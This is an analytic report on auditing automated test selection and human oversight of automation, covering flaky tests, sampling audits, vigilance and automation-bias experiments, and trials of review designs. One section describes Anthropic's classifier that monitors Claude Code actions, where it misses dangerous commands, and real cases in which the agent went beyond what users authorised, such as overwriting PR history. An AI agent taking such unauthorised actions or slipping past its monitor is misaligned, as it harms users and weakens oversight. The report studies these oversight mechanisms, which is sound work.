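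The imbalance can be worse than that in practice. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,833,831 flaky failures and 17,171 real ones, or 107 to 1, across 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Every build had at least one flaky test. Google reported on its testing blog in 2016 that about 84% of the switches from pass to fail in its system involved a flaky test. Flaky failures make up a much smaller share in other projects. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) cites research on the Travis CI service in which 13% of failures were flaky, and *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) cites earlier work that found flaky and true failures about equally common.

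The remedy is to rerun each failure. If a test fails at random with probability f, the chance that it fails x times in a row is f^x. Google's engineers choose x so that this chance is no more than one in 100 million. Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023), in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding*, give the formula:

x = log(1 − C) / log(f), rounded up

C is the confidence they want, 0.99999999. They never set f below 0.1, so every check gets at least eight reruns. A test that fails half the time needs 27. For the shop's audit, eight reruns of each of the 123 failures would add about 1,000 runs to the original 120,000. The shop should also run each failing test on the code as it was before the change, because the test may already have been broken.

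Repetition can't remove every random failure, because the reruns aren't fully independent. A test may fail whenever the machine is busy, or only at certain times of day. Google therefore repeats some of its checks 17 hours later and varies the order in which it runs the old and new code.

If a company uses a model to predict which tests are flaky and leaves them out of the audit, it may miss many real faults. Haben and colleagues trained a model on the words in each test's code. When it labelled a failure flaky, it was right 99.2% of the time, but only because flaky failures were so much more common than real ones. It also labelled 1,768 of 2,320 real failures flaky, or 76%. Even a perfect list of flaky tests wouldn't have solved the problem, since tests that had been flaky at some point also revealed more than a third of the real faults. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026)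 gives another reason to doubt such models. It attributes earlier good results partly to accidental patterns in the data, such as tests whose code was missing, and concludes that the code alone may not be enough to identify a flaky test.

Rerunning the whole suite many times to find every flaky test in advance isn't practical either. *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History* (2023) cites findings that it takes at least 100 reruns on average to detect half of a suite's flaky tests. An audit takes fewer runs because only the tests that fail need to be repeated.

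Reruns can miss real faults that appear only some of the time. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026) describes a common practice, used for SAP's database, of rerunning a failed test three times and accepting it if any rerun passes. If a timing error in the product makes a test fail half the time, this practice will dismiss the failure seven times out of eight. The Chromium figures have the same weakness, because Haben and colleagues counted a failure as real only if every rerun failed.

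### When people have to do the checking

Google already runs a large automated audit, though it covers blamed changes rather than skipped tests. A program called the verifier checks the software that assigns blame. It reruns tests for a random 1% of that software's conclusions and for the first conclusion against each blamed change. It labels the two samples separately so that engineers can calculate an accuracy for each, and it alerts the team if accuracy drops. In 60 days the verifier checked 144,130 conclusions.

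Someone then has to check the verifier, and the limit becomes how many of its conclusions people can review. Engineers checked about 250 by hand and found two mistakes, from which Kondareddy and colleagues put the verifier's accuracy at 99.2 ± 3.3%. The upper end of that range is 102.5%, which is impossible, and the paper doesn't explain how the margin was calculated. For two errors in 250, the exact 95% binomial interval is 0.10% to 2.86% for the error rate, or 97.1% to 99.9% for accuracy. The measurement is therefore more precise than the paper suggests, but the highest plausible error rate is still almost 30 times the lowest.

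If the share of errors stayed the same, the 5,000 hand checks that the paper calls for would shrink the margin of error to about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

Overall accuracy also gives too favorable a picture of a verifier. About 245 of the 250 conclusions were correct to begin with, so a program that approved everything would have scored 98%. The verifier is meant to catch wrong conclusions, and it caught three out of five. The exact confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 5% to 85%, so the hand check shows almost nothing about how well it catches them. Among 5,000 conclusions, about 100 would be wrong, enough to measure the miss rate to within ten percentage points.

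The 250 were changes that Google's system had reversed automatically for teams that volunteered for a trial, so they were not a random sample. Google generally limits automatic reversal to changes that break at least ten tests. Blame is more reliable for those changes, so the verifier may do worse on ordinary ones.

### How lawyers sample discarded documents

Lawyers have the closest established practice to an audit of skipped tests. In a large lawsuit, each side must hand over its relevant documents and may have millions to search. Software ranks them by likely relevance, and people read from the top until they find few new relevant ones. Lawyers call the unread documents the null set. To check it, they have people read a random sample, called an elusion sample. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate.

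ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on a trade association's website by Douglas Forrest, an executive at a document-review company, works through an example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave four million unread. A sample of 2,000 unread documents contains 40 relevant ones, so the elusion rate is 2%. That sounds low, but 2% of four million is 80,000 documents. The estimated recall is

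250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000) = 76%

Sampling error alone means this figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 81%. But Forrest mainly objects that the calculation assumes the reviewers made no mistakes. In the example, samples of 500 from each of the two piles they read show that only 90% of the documents marked relevant are relevant, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant too. The reviewers therefore found 225,000 relevant documents and wrongly rejected 300,000. Another 80,000 relevant documents were never read, so recall falls to 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

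The numbers in the example are invented, but there are real cases with similar gaps. O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review*, compared review methods on the same set of documents. According to ACEDS, the elusion method put recall at 94% in one comparison where a sample of all the documents gave 65%, and at 91% in another where the fuller sample gave 55%. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a review with 100% recall by elusion sample and 64% when an expert read a random sample of the whole collection. Courts in the Uber and insulin-pricing lawsuits have refused to accept elusion samples alone. (Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and two authors of the 2024 comparison own the trademark on the method that did best in it.)

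An audit limited to skipped tests would miss real failures in tests that ran but that somebody dismissed as flaky. These are the equivalent of relevant documents that reviewers wrongly reject in electronic discovery. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, point out that the recall of the whole process is the product of the recall at each stage. If the software finds 85% of the relevant documents and the reviewers recognise 85% of those, the process finds 72%. Similarly, if a selector has 95% recall and engineers recognise 80% of the real failures, they catch only 76% of the faults that the full set of tests would reveal.

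Grossman and Cormack also recall a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals searched until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On average they had found 20%. The results looked good because 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and the searchers could not see what they had missed. A manager who sees a test selector find real faults every day could easily overestimate the share it catches in the same way.

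Sampling is harder for lawyers in one respect, because a person has to read every sampled document. That keeps samples in the low thousands, which is enough to measure an elusion rate of 2% but far too few for a rate of 1 in 40,000. ACEDS's *There is no one size fits all sample size appropriate for TAR* says that sampling the whole collection becomes a burden when relevant documents are rare, which is one reason lawyers use elusion samples instead. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the help page for a widely used review program, recommends sampling all documents if the user is unsure. Test engineers have less reason to keep samples small, since a rerun takes six seconds of machine time.

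### Why election audits need so few ballots

Some election audits reach a firm conclusion from a small sample. A risk-limiting audit checks paper ballots against the reported result and keeps drawing ballots until the evidence for that result is strong enough. If it never is, officials count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit, often 5%, is the highest chance that the audit will let a wrong result stand.

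A simplified calculation shows why the sample can be small. Suppose auditors compare individual ballots with the voting system's record of each one, and the reported winner leads by a share m of all ballots. One misread ballot can shift the lead by at most two votes, so if the reported winner actually lost, the system must have misread at least m/2 of the ballots. By the rule of three, finding no misread ballots in a sample of 3 / (m/2), or 6/m, rules that out with 95% confidence. A 10% lead needs a sample of about 60 ballots and a 1% lead about 600, whether the electorate is a hundred thousand or ten million.

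Stark (2023), a statistician who originated these audits, calculates that a statewide contest in California would need about 70 ballots if auditors could compare single ballots with the records, and about 26,700 if they had to compare whole batches. Georgia's 2022 audit used batches and examined more than 231,000 ballot cards. The online calculator *rlacalc* takes the margin, the risk limit and any discrepancies found so far as inputs. Wisconsin Election Integrity's *An Illustrated Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* explains the procedure with playing cards, each of which strengthens or weakens confidence in the reported result.

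The number of skipped tests likewise does not appear in the 3/n formula, so a company with a billion skips a day needs no larger a sample than the shop to rule out the same failure rate, though that rate would mean more missed failures. But test selection has no winner, so there is no margin until people set a limit. If the shop tolerates one wrong skip in 10,000 and the true rate is one in a million, 30,000 reruns will almost certainly find no wrong skips, which is enough to rule out a rate above the limit. If it tolerates only two in a million, it needs about ten million reruns, and a selector with the same true rate would still fail the audit one time in five, even though it meets the standard.

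An audit needs few reruns when the selector misses far fewer failures than the limit allows, and many when it is close to the limit. Managers have to choose the limit before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick one that the selector passes.

### Rare, grave faults

The main objection to relying on audits is that they produce a rate, and a low rate doesn't prevent a serious fault, such as one that charges every customer twice. The objection is correct for any single fault. If the shop reruns 1% of its skipped tests, it has a 1% chance of rerunning the one that would catch that fault.

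Audits are much better at finding persistent errors in the selector's rules than isolated mistakes, because a repeated error gives the sample more chances to include it. Suppose a code reorganisation makes the selector score a payment test near zero from then on, so it keeps skipping a test that would fail every time. After 100 such skips, a 1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and after 300 the chance is 95%.

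An audit can also lead to action. Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier*, the guide to another document-review program, tells users to retrain a model until its elusion rate is acceptable. A company could go further and run every test after an audit goes badly.

Suppose the shop reruns 100,000 skipped tests a day, which adds about 10% to its testing, and goes back to running everything if it confirms three failures in a week. If one in a million skipped tests would have failed, the shop would expect to find 0.7 failures a week and would stop skipping tests needlessly about once every 29 weeks. If the rate rose to ten in a million, it would expect to find seven failures a week and would stop skipping tests within the week 97% of the time. By then, the selector could have missed 630 failures. Whether that matters depends on whether the shop has already released the code.

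Faults too serious to risk even once call for a rule that the selector may not skip certain tests. If the shop has 200 payment tests, running all of them on every change takes 20 minutes on one machine or two minutes on ten. An audit helps to choose these tests by showing where escapes occur, but it can't identify a serious fault that has never happened or one that no existing test would catch. Kondareddy and colleagues mention planting artificial faults, instead of waiting for rare ones, and checking whether the selected tests find them. They say that how to do this is an open problem for selectors like theirs, which use information about a change, such as its size and history, but not the code itself.

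People still decide what the limits should be. In *SafeRevert*, Henderson and colleagues accept a method for reversing changes automatically only if fewer than 1% of its reversals are mistaken and it makes no more than five mistakes a day. They chose these figures to suit the two engineers on call each week, who must investigate every mistake and explain it to the developers affected. They concede that these limits are subjective. A limit based on staff workload may differ from one based on harm to customers, and people can use an audit to enforce either.

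The audit itself can have bugs. While Henderson and colleagues were preparing their study, a typo in the verifier put ">" in one comparison where it should have had ">=". Some wrongly blamed changes got stuck in a queue, waiting for one more test run, and about 15% of the data had no verdict. The missing cases were therefore disproportionately wrongly blamed changes. Henderson and colleagues had noticed the gap and counted every missing case as an error when judging their own method, so its results barely changed once they fixed the bug. Leaving those cases out would have made the software look more accurate than it was. A company that audits skipped tests should likewise report how many sampled tests never produced a result, and count them as failures until somebody finds out why.

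## Experiments on how well people watch automation that is usually right

Even with a good audit, people still review cases that are nearly all fine. A developer who approves flagged skips and an engineer who reads the monthly escape rate both learn to expect nothing wrong. Turan had to assume how quickly such a reviewer's reliability falls. Psychologists have measured this decline since the 1940s, mostly by having students watch instruments, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested more than a thousand people who were approving a coding agent's actions. None of these experiments used skipped tests, so how far the results apply depends on how closely the tasks match.

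### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find the best shift length for airborne radar operators. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 steps, and the observer had to report each skip. Some observers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

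Skips are easy to spot, yet observers missed many more after the first half-hour and did not improve for the rest of the session. A break restored their performance completely. In one two-hour version, observers also had to wait for a telephone message, and waiting made them worse overall. The message came after an hour and urged them to try harder, and they then improved sharply. In another version, Mackworth warned observers to expect more skips at a certain point, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, counts the telephone call as a helpful interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

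The review also plots three early experiments from different laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals that observers caught fell from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other. These declines are clear, but much smaller than the fall from 100% to 20% in Turan's model.

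### Why observers miss more

An observer may catch fewer faults because they have become worse at telling faulty cases from healthy ones, or because they now need more evidence before reporting a fault. Researchers separate these causes with signal detection theory, which treats each case as giving the observer some amount of evidence of a fault. Faulty cases give more evidence on average than healthy ones, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer reports a fault.

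Suppose a fresh reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the averages. By the end of the shift this reviewer catches only half of the faults, which could have happened in several ways:

| What changed during the shift | Faults caught | Healthy cases wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh reviewer) | 84% | 16% |
| The reviewer demands more evidence | 50% | 2% |
| The reviewer sees the difference less clearly | 50% | 16% |
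| The reviewer looks away two-fifths of the time | 50% | 10% |

Researchers can tell these explanations apart only by looking at false alarms, and they have disagreed from the start about which explanation is right. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers demand more evidence before reporting a signal as time goes on, while J. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that observers become less sensitive. Baddeley and Colquhoun later showed people a row of six disks every two seconds and asked them to report when one disk was slightly larger, as it was in 2% to 36% of the rows. Over time people made fewer reports, both correct and mistaken, but their sensitivity held steady.

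Some early researchers thought the pace of work explained the difference, with sensitivity falling mainly when cases arrive quickly. *The vigilance decrement* describes recent doubts about whether sensitivity falls much. Observers in many of the studies raised very few false alarms, and when someone stops looking for a while, the results can resemble a loss of sensitivity. A company that records only the faults its reviewers catch can't tell whether they need clearer information, a different sense of how serious a miss is, or a break.

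### Watching a machine while doing something else

Mackworth's observers worked without automation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They also had to detect any malfunction the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some people, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

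After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. The constant condition included a routine with low reliability, so consistency seems to have reduced their checking more than high reliability did. This is a problem for people overseeing a test selector, because companies want a selector that behaves the same way every day.

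The effect disappeared when monitoring was people's only task. They then detected failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. This may not contradict Mackworth's findings, because the sessions lasted only half an hour, which is about when his observers, who had only a clock to watch, began to do worse. A developer who approves skipped tests is usually in the middle of writing code, which is closer to the version of the experiment in which people had other tasks.

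Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then compared people doing the same task with and without an automated aid, and published the results in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid was correct on 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

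| | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid failed to announce an event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The 6.0 follows by subtraction from the totals. For the six unannounced events, the researchers accepted any response as a sign that the student had noticed.)

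Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, although their instruments showed that the instructions were wrong. They still did better overall than students without it, because the aid helped on far more events than it hurt. If these rates held for other aids and all mistakes were equally bad, any aid that was right more than about 80% of the time would raise the total score.

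The experiment therefore supports using the aid, but not relying on the person using it to catch its mistakes. A company relies on developers in this way when it asks them to approve a selector's decisions to skip tests.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Too much trust is therefore too simple an explanation for their mistakes, although students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often did make fewer mistakes. All the students had an advantage that test engineers lack, because the right answer was always on the screen.

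### When faults are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers now call the low-prevalence effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) reports that rarity typically lowers the rates of both correct reports and false alarms. People seem to demand more evidence before reporting a target and to give up sooner when they don't find one. Some misses may be due to haste, because people can catch their own mistakes when they are allowed to correct their last answer.

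In the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the psychologist Stephen Mitroff describes data from a larger test, a game in which players look for illegal items. Of the 78 kinds of item, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

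Mitroff stresses that people respond to how often each kind of target appears. About 0.5% to 1% of mammograms show cancer, but any particular sign of it can be ten times rarer. A reviewer of skipped tests might similarly learn to recognise the selector's usual mistakes and overlook a kind that turns up once a year.

Faults were more common in all of these experiments than they are in test selection. Mackworth's pointer skipped about once in 100 steps, and the rarest items in the game appeared somewhat less than once in 670 cases. At Google's rate of one breakage in 40,000, a reviewer spending ten seconds on each case would meet one about every 111 hours. At the online shop's rate of one wrong skip in a million, the wait would be almost 70 working weeks. Researchers could hardly run an experiment at that rate, because each reviewer would encounter less than one wrong skip a year on average.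 The laboratory results suggest that such a reviewer would miss most faults, but nobody can derive an exact miss rate from them.

### Pilots, training and a second pair of eyes

Most of these people were students, but in their 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also find that automation bias affects both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

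Expertise does not always keep people from acting on a false alert. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which airline pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco and the alert system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that shutting down the engine without other signs would be less safe.

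But training can help with one kind of error, which is following wrong instructions. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs with an aid that again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Students with ordinary training followed 3.8 of the six wrong instructions on average, while those who learned about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6. Telling students they must verify every instruction had no reliable effect, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one or adding a second crew member.

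None of this reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This matters for the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias. Awareness made people less likely to follow a bad suggestion, but it did not help them notice the machine's omissions, and a wrongly skipped test is an omission.

### People and a classifier on dangerous commands

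In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the developer for permission before it edits files or runs commands. In auto mode, an AI classifier allows or blocks the riskier actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) directly compares the classifier with people.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in a special test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Once per tester, partway through a session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran. Anthropic also checked how the classifier handled the same commands.

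People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six.

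The testers did worse as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline fits Turan's model, but the reviewer in that model is perfect until tired, whereas these testers approved five out of six dangerous commands near the beginning. Long sessions therefore can't explain most of their misses, and shorter shifts would not have prevented them.

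With more than a thousand testers, sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. How well the test represents real work is less certain. The testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose from a bad command, so a developer at work might read more carefully. On the other hand, testers who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the people who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. It also doesn't report how many safe commands testers rejected, so readers can't tell whether testers who saw the dangerous prompt later had stopped looking or had become harder to alarm.

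The commands were also clearly dangerous, and Anthropic built the classifier to block such commands. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a harder test with 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting its history. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

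Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells coding agents and gains when customers let them run longer. It published the comparison in a product announcement, which also reports that auto-mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Yet bias in the design would have to be very large to reverse the outcome. Developers three times as vigilant as the testers would stop 41% of the dangerous commands, still less than half the classifier's rate.

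The comparison is also with how people typically click through prompts. In the earlier post, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers choose their own mode and may keep manual approval for riskier work, and because a model graded the harm.

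### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to the earlier post and 97% according to the August 2026 post. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which it calls approval fatigue, but the rate alone isn't enough evidence of that.

A developer's approval rate doesn't show whether they catch dangerous commands. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous. A developer who reads every prompt and rejects the dangerous command along with 29 clumsy or unnecessary ones has an approval rate of 97%, and so does one who rejects 30 clumsy commands and approves the dangerous one. A perfect reviewer who objected only to danger would approve 99.9%, which would look even less careful. Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

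Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. But a plan contains many more choices that a developer could reasonably dislike than a single command does, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are more telling. Sixty-two per cent of users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. These users aren't reading the prompts badly, but have decided that the prompts aren't worth their time, which may be the right decision for some projects.

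### Other studies of people overseeing coding agents

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes with no visible sign. They caught these silent defects more often immediately after a visible failure, but less so if the agent did something correctly in between. After failing a task that had seemed to go well, one participant suspected a trap and checked more thoroughly in the next round.

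People overseeing a test selector would rarely get such a jolt, because wrongly skipped tests leave no trace. An audit could provide one by showing developers real bugs that escaped because tests were skipped. But if the effect fades as quickly as it did here, an annual audit report would not keep them alert for long.

Researchers know less about how people decide to approve requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that no earlier study had examined how developers understand and decide on individual permission requests as they come up. Anthropic's experiment recorded what people approved but not why. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers published three months after Anthropic's results, still only hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. It also hypothesizes that developers who watch the agent's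 output, and interrupt when needed, pay less attention to the requests themselves. If so, a developer who approves a request without reading it may still be supervising the agent by watching its output.

### When it makes sense to look less often

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more general objection to research on complacency. A person with several tasks should spend little time checking a machine that rarely fails, and even someone who divides their attention perfectly will then miss some failures. In a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Missed signals prove complacency only if the person checked less often than they should have.

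A simple calculation shows how often that is. Suppose the shop's engineer checks the selector every T days. Frequent checks take time, but a fault in the selector that starts between checks goes unnoticed for T/2 days on average. The total cost per day is

cost of a check / T + failure rate × daily cost of an unnoticed failure × T / 2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2 × cost of a check / (failure rate × daily cost of an unnoticed failure))

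If a check takes half an hour, the selector breaks once in 100 days on average, and each day of an unnoticed failure wastes two hours of engineers' time, the engineer should check about every seven days. If the selector breaks only a quarter as often, the best interval doubles to about 14 days, and the engineer takes twice as long on average to notice a failure. Checking less often is the correct response to higher reliability, but an experimenter who measured only the delay would conclude that the engineer had become complacent.

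Something similar applies to judging single cases. If one case in 100 is faulty, the reviewer with a d′ of 2 from the earlier example makes the fewest total mistakes by demanding so much evidence that they catch only 10% of the faults. If a missed fault is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they should catch 84%. Part of the low-prevalence effect could therefore come from people treating misses and false alarms as equally bad when their employer does not.

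Whether permission prompts are worth reading depends on how much damage a dangerous command could do. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read, a developer spends about 28 hours reading for every dangerous command. That time is worth spending when the command could delete a customer database, but not on a scratch project that the developer could restore in an hour.

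Researchers have to record when people look, as well as what they miss, to tell complacency from a sensible decision to check less often. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes this approach, applying a model of ideal attention in a flight simulation to data from an earlier experiment. The ideal was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than others, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made them worse, so their poor monitoring probably had another cause.

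Other results are harder to explain as good use of attention. Skitka's students steered no better with the aid than students without it, which suggests that they weren't looking at the gauges less in order to steer better. The pilots broke a rule that they endorsed minutes later. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* had little reason to relax after one correct result, because it is weak evidence that a coding agent has become reliable.

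How a company should respond depends on why people rarely check the automation. Alberdi and colleagues warn that terms such as "over-reliance" lead organisations to favour training and new procedures, which don't address every cause of the behaviour. If people skip checks because checking is slow and failures do little harm, faster checks will help more than a course on automation bias.

An engineer at the shop who opens the selector's report every two weeks may be checking as often as the selector's failure rate justifies. The engineer is complacent if, after an audit finds that escapes have increased tenfold, they still wait two weeks or open the report and don't notice the increase.

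## Experiments on designs meant to improve human review

Teaching the students in Skitka's study about automation bias did not help them notice what their automated aid had left out. A company can instead change the review process by assigning people to riskier cases, letting software decide how many people read each case, planting known faults in the queue, or hiding the machine's answer until reviewers have given their own. Researchers have tested all of these methods, but they have mostly measured what reviewers did and seldom measured whether harm decreased.

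### Extra reviewers for the riskiest changes

Meta uses a language model to estimate the chance that a code change will cause an incident once it is in use. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of a workflow built on this score. When a change scores in the top 5%, the software assigns an extra reviewer who has recently worked on the same files or with the change's author. If the author tries to merge the change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, a warning appears, which the author can bypass by giving a brief reason, such as an urgent fix. Authors can avoid the warning altogether by adding a safe way to withdraw the new code, or by reworking the change until its score drops below the threshold.

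The trial ran for five weeks and covered 15,794 high-risk changes, about half of which went through the new workflow:

| Outcome | Relative difference with the workflow |
|---|---|
| Changes whose final version scored below the threshold | +9.56% |
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% |
| Long comments from reviewers | +9% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions of each change | +4.89% |
| Active reviewing time | +0.97% |
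| Time from publishing a change to merging it | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |

These are relative differences, and Meta does not publish the underlying rates. For example, if 20 in 100 high-risk changes would have dropped below the threshold without the workflow, about 22 did with it.

Active reviewing time rose only slightly, which is odd for a workflow that adds a reviewer. If the figure is the total for all of a change's reviewers, either the extra person read very little or the others read less because someone else was also reviewing.

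### Whether a lower risk score means fewer faults

An author can lower the score by removing a fault. But the model also uses information that accompanies the code, so a better description might lower the score without making the program safer. Splitting a risky change into two smaller ones might do the same. Authors have a reason to try, because changes that score below the threshold skip the extra review. The score may predict incidents less well once authors start trying to lower it.

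Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a model's output, and that improving it may not prevent incidents. Their second trial gives another reason for doubt. It compared two ways of choosing the extra reviewer on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%. With the newer method, the recommended reviewers wrote 9.94% more comments and active reviewing time rose by 10.79%, but the share of changes ending below the threshold did not differ significantly. Closer reading did not measurably lower the score, so much of the improvement in the first trial may have come from authors reacting to the warning. (The second trial was only a third of the size, however, and could have missed a modest effect.)

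Counting incidents would settle the matter, but a trial needs many more changes to detect a small reduction in something rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

If one high-risk change in 100 causes an incident and the workflow prevents a tenth of those incidents, each group would need about 148,000 changes to detect the effect. At the pace of the first trial, Meta would need nearly two years to collect them. If the workflow prevented half of the incidents, 4,700 changes per group would be enough. The trial had more than that, so on these assumptions Meta could check its existing records for a large effect. Until it does, the trial is good evidence that the workflow changes how authors and reviewers behave, but weak evidence that it prevents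 faults.

### Letting software decide how many people read a case

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, though many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard double reading or to a procedure in which software set the amount of reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the rule. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10:

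| Risk score | Radiologists who read it | Further help |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | None |
| 8–9 | One | Marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | Marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% | Two | Marks, and an instruction to recall the woman unless the alarm was obviously false |

The radiologists could see the risk score in every case. If the software failed to score an examination, two people read it as usual.

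Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report that the procedure cut the number of readings by 44.2%. All 53,043 examinations in the software group were read at least once, and about 3,800 high-risk examinations and 368 without a score were read a second time. Two radiologists also discussed each of 2,023 difficult cases. Counting each discussion as two readings, the total was about 61,000, compared with about 110,000 in the other group. Because somebody still read every examination, no rule of this kind could have saved much more than half of the work, which is far less than a test selector saves when it skips 90% of tests.

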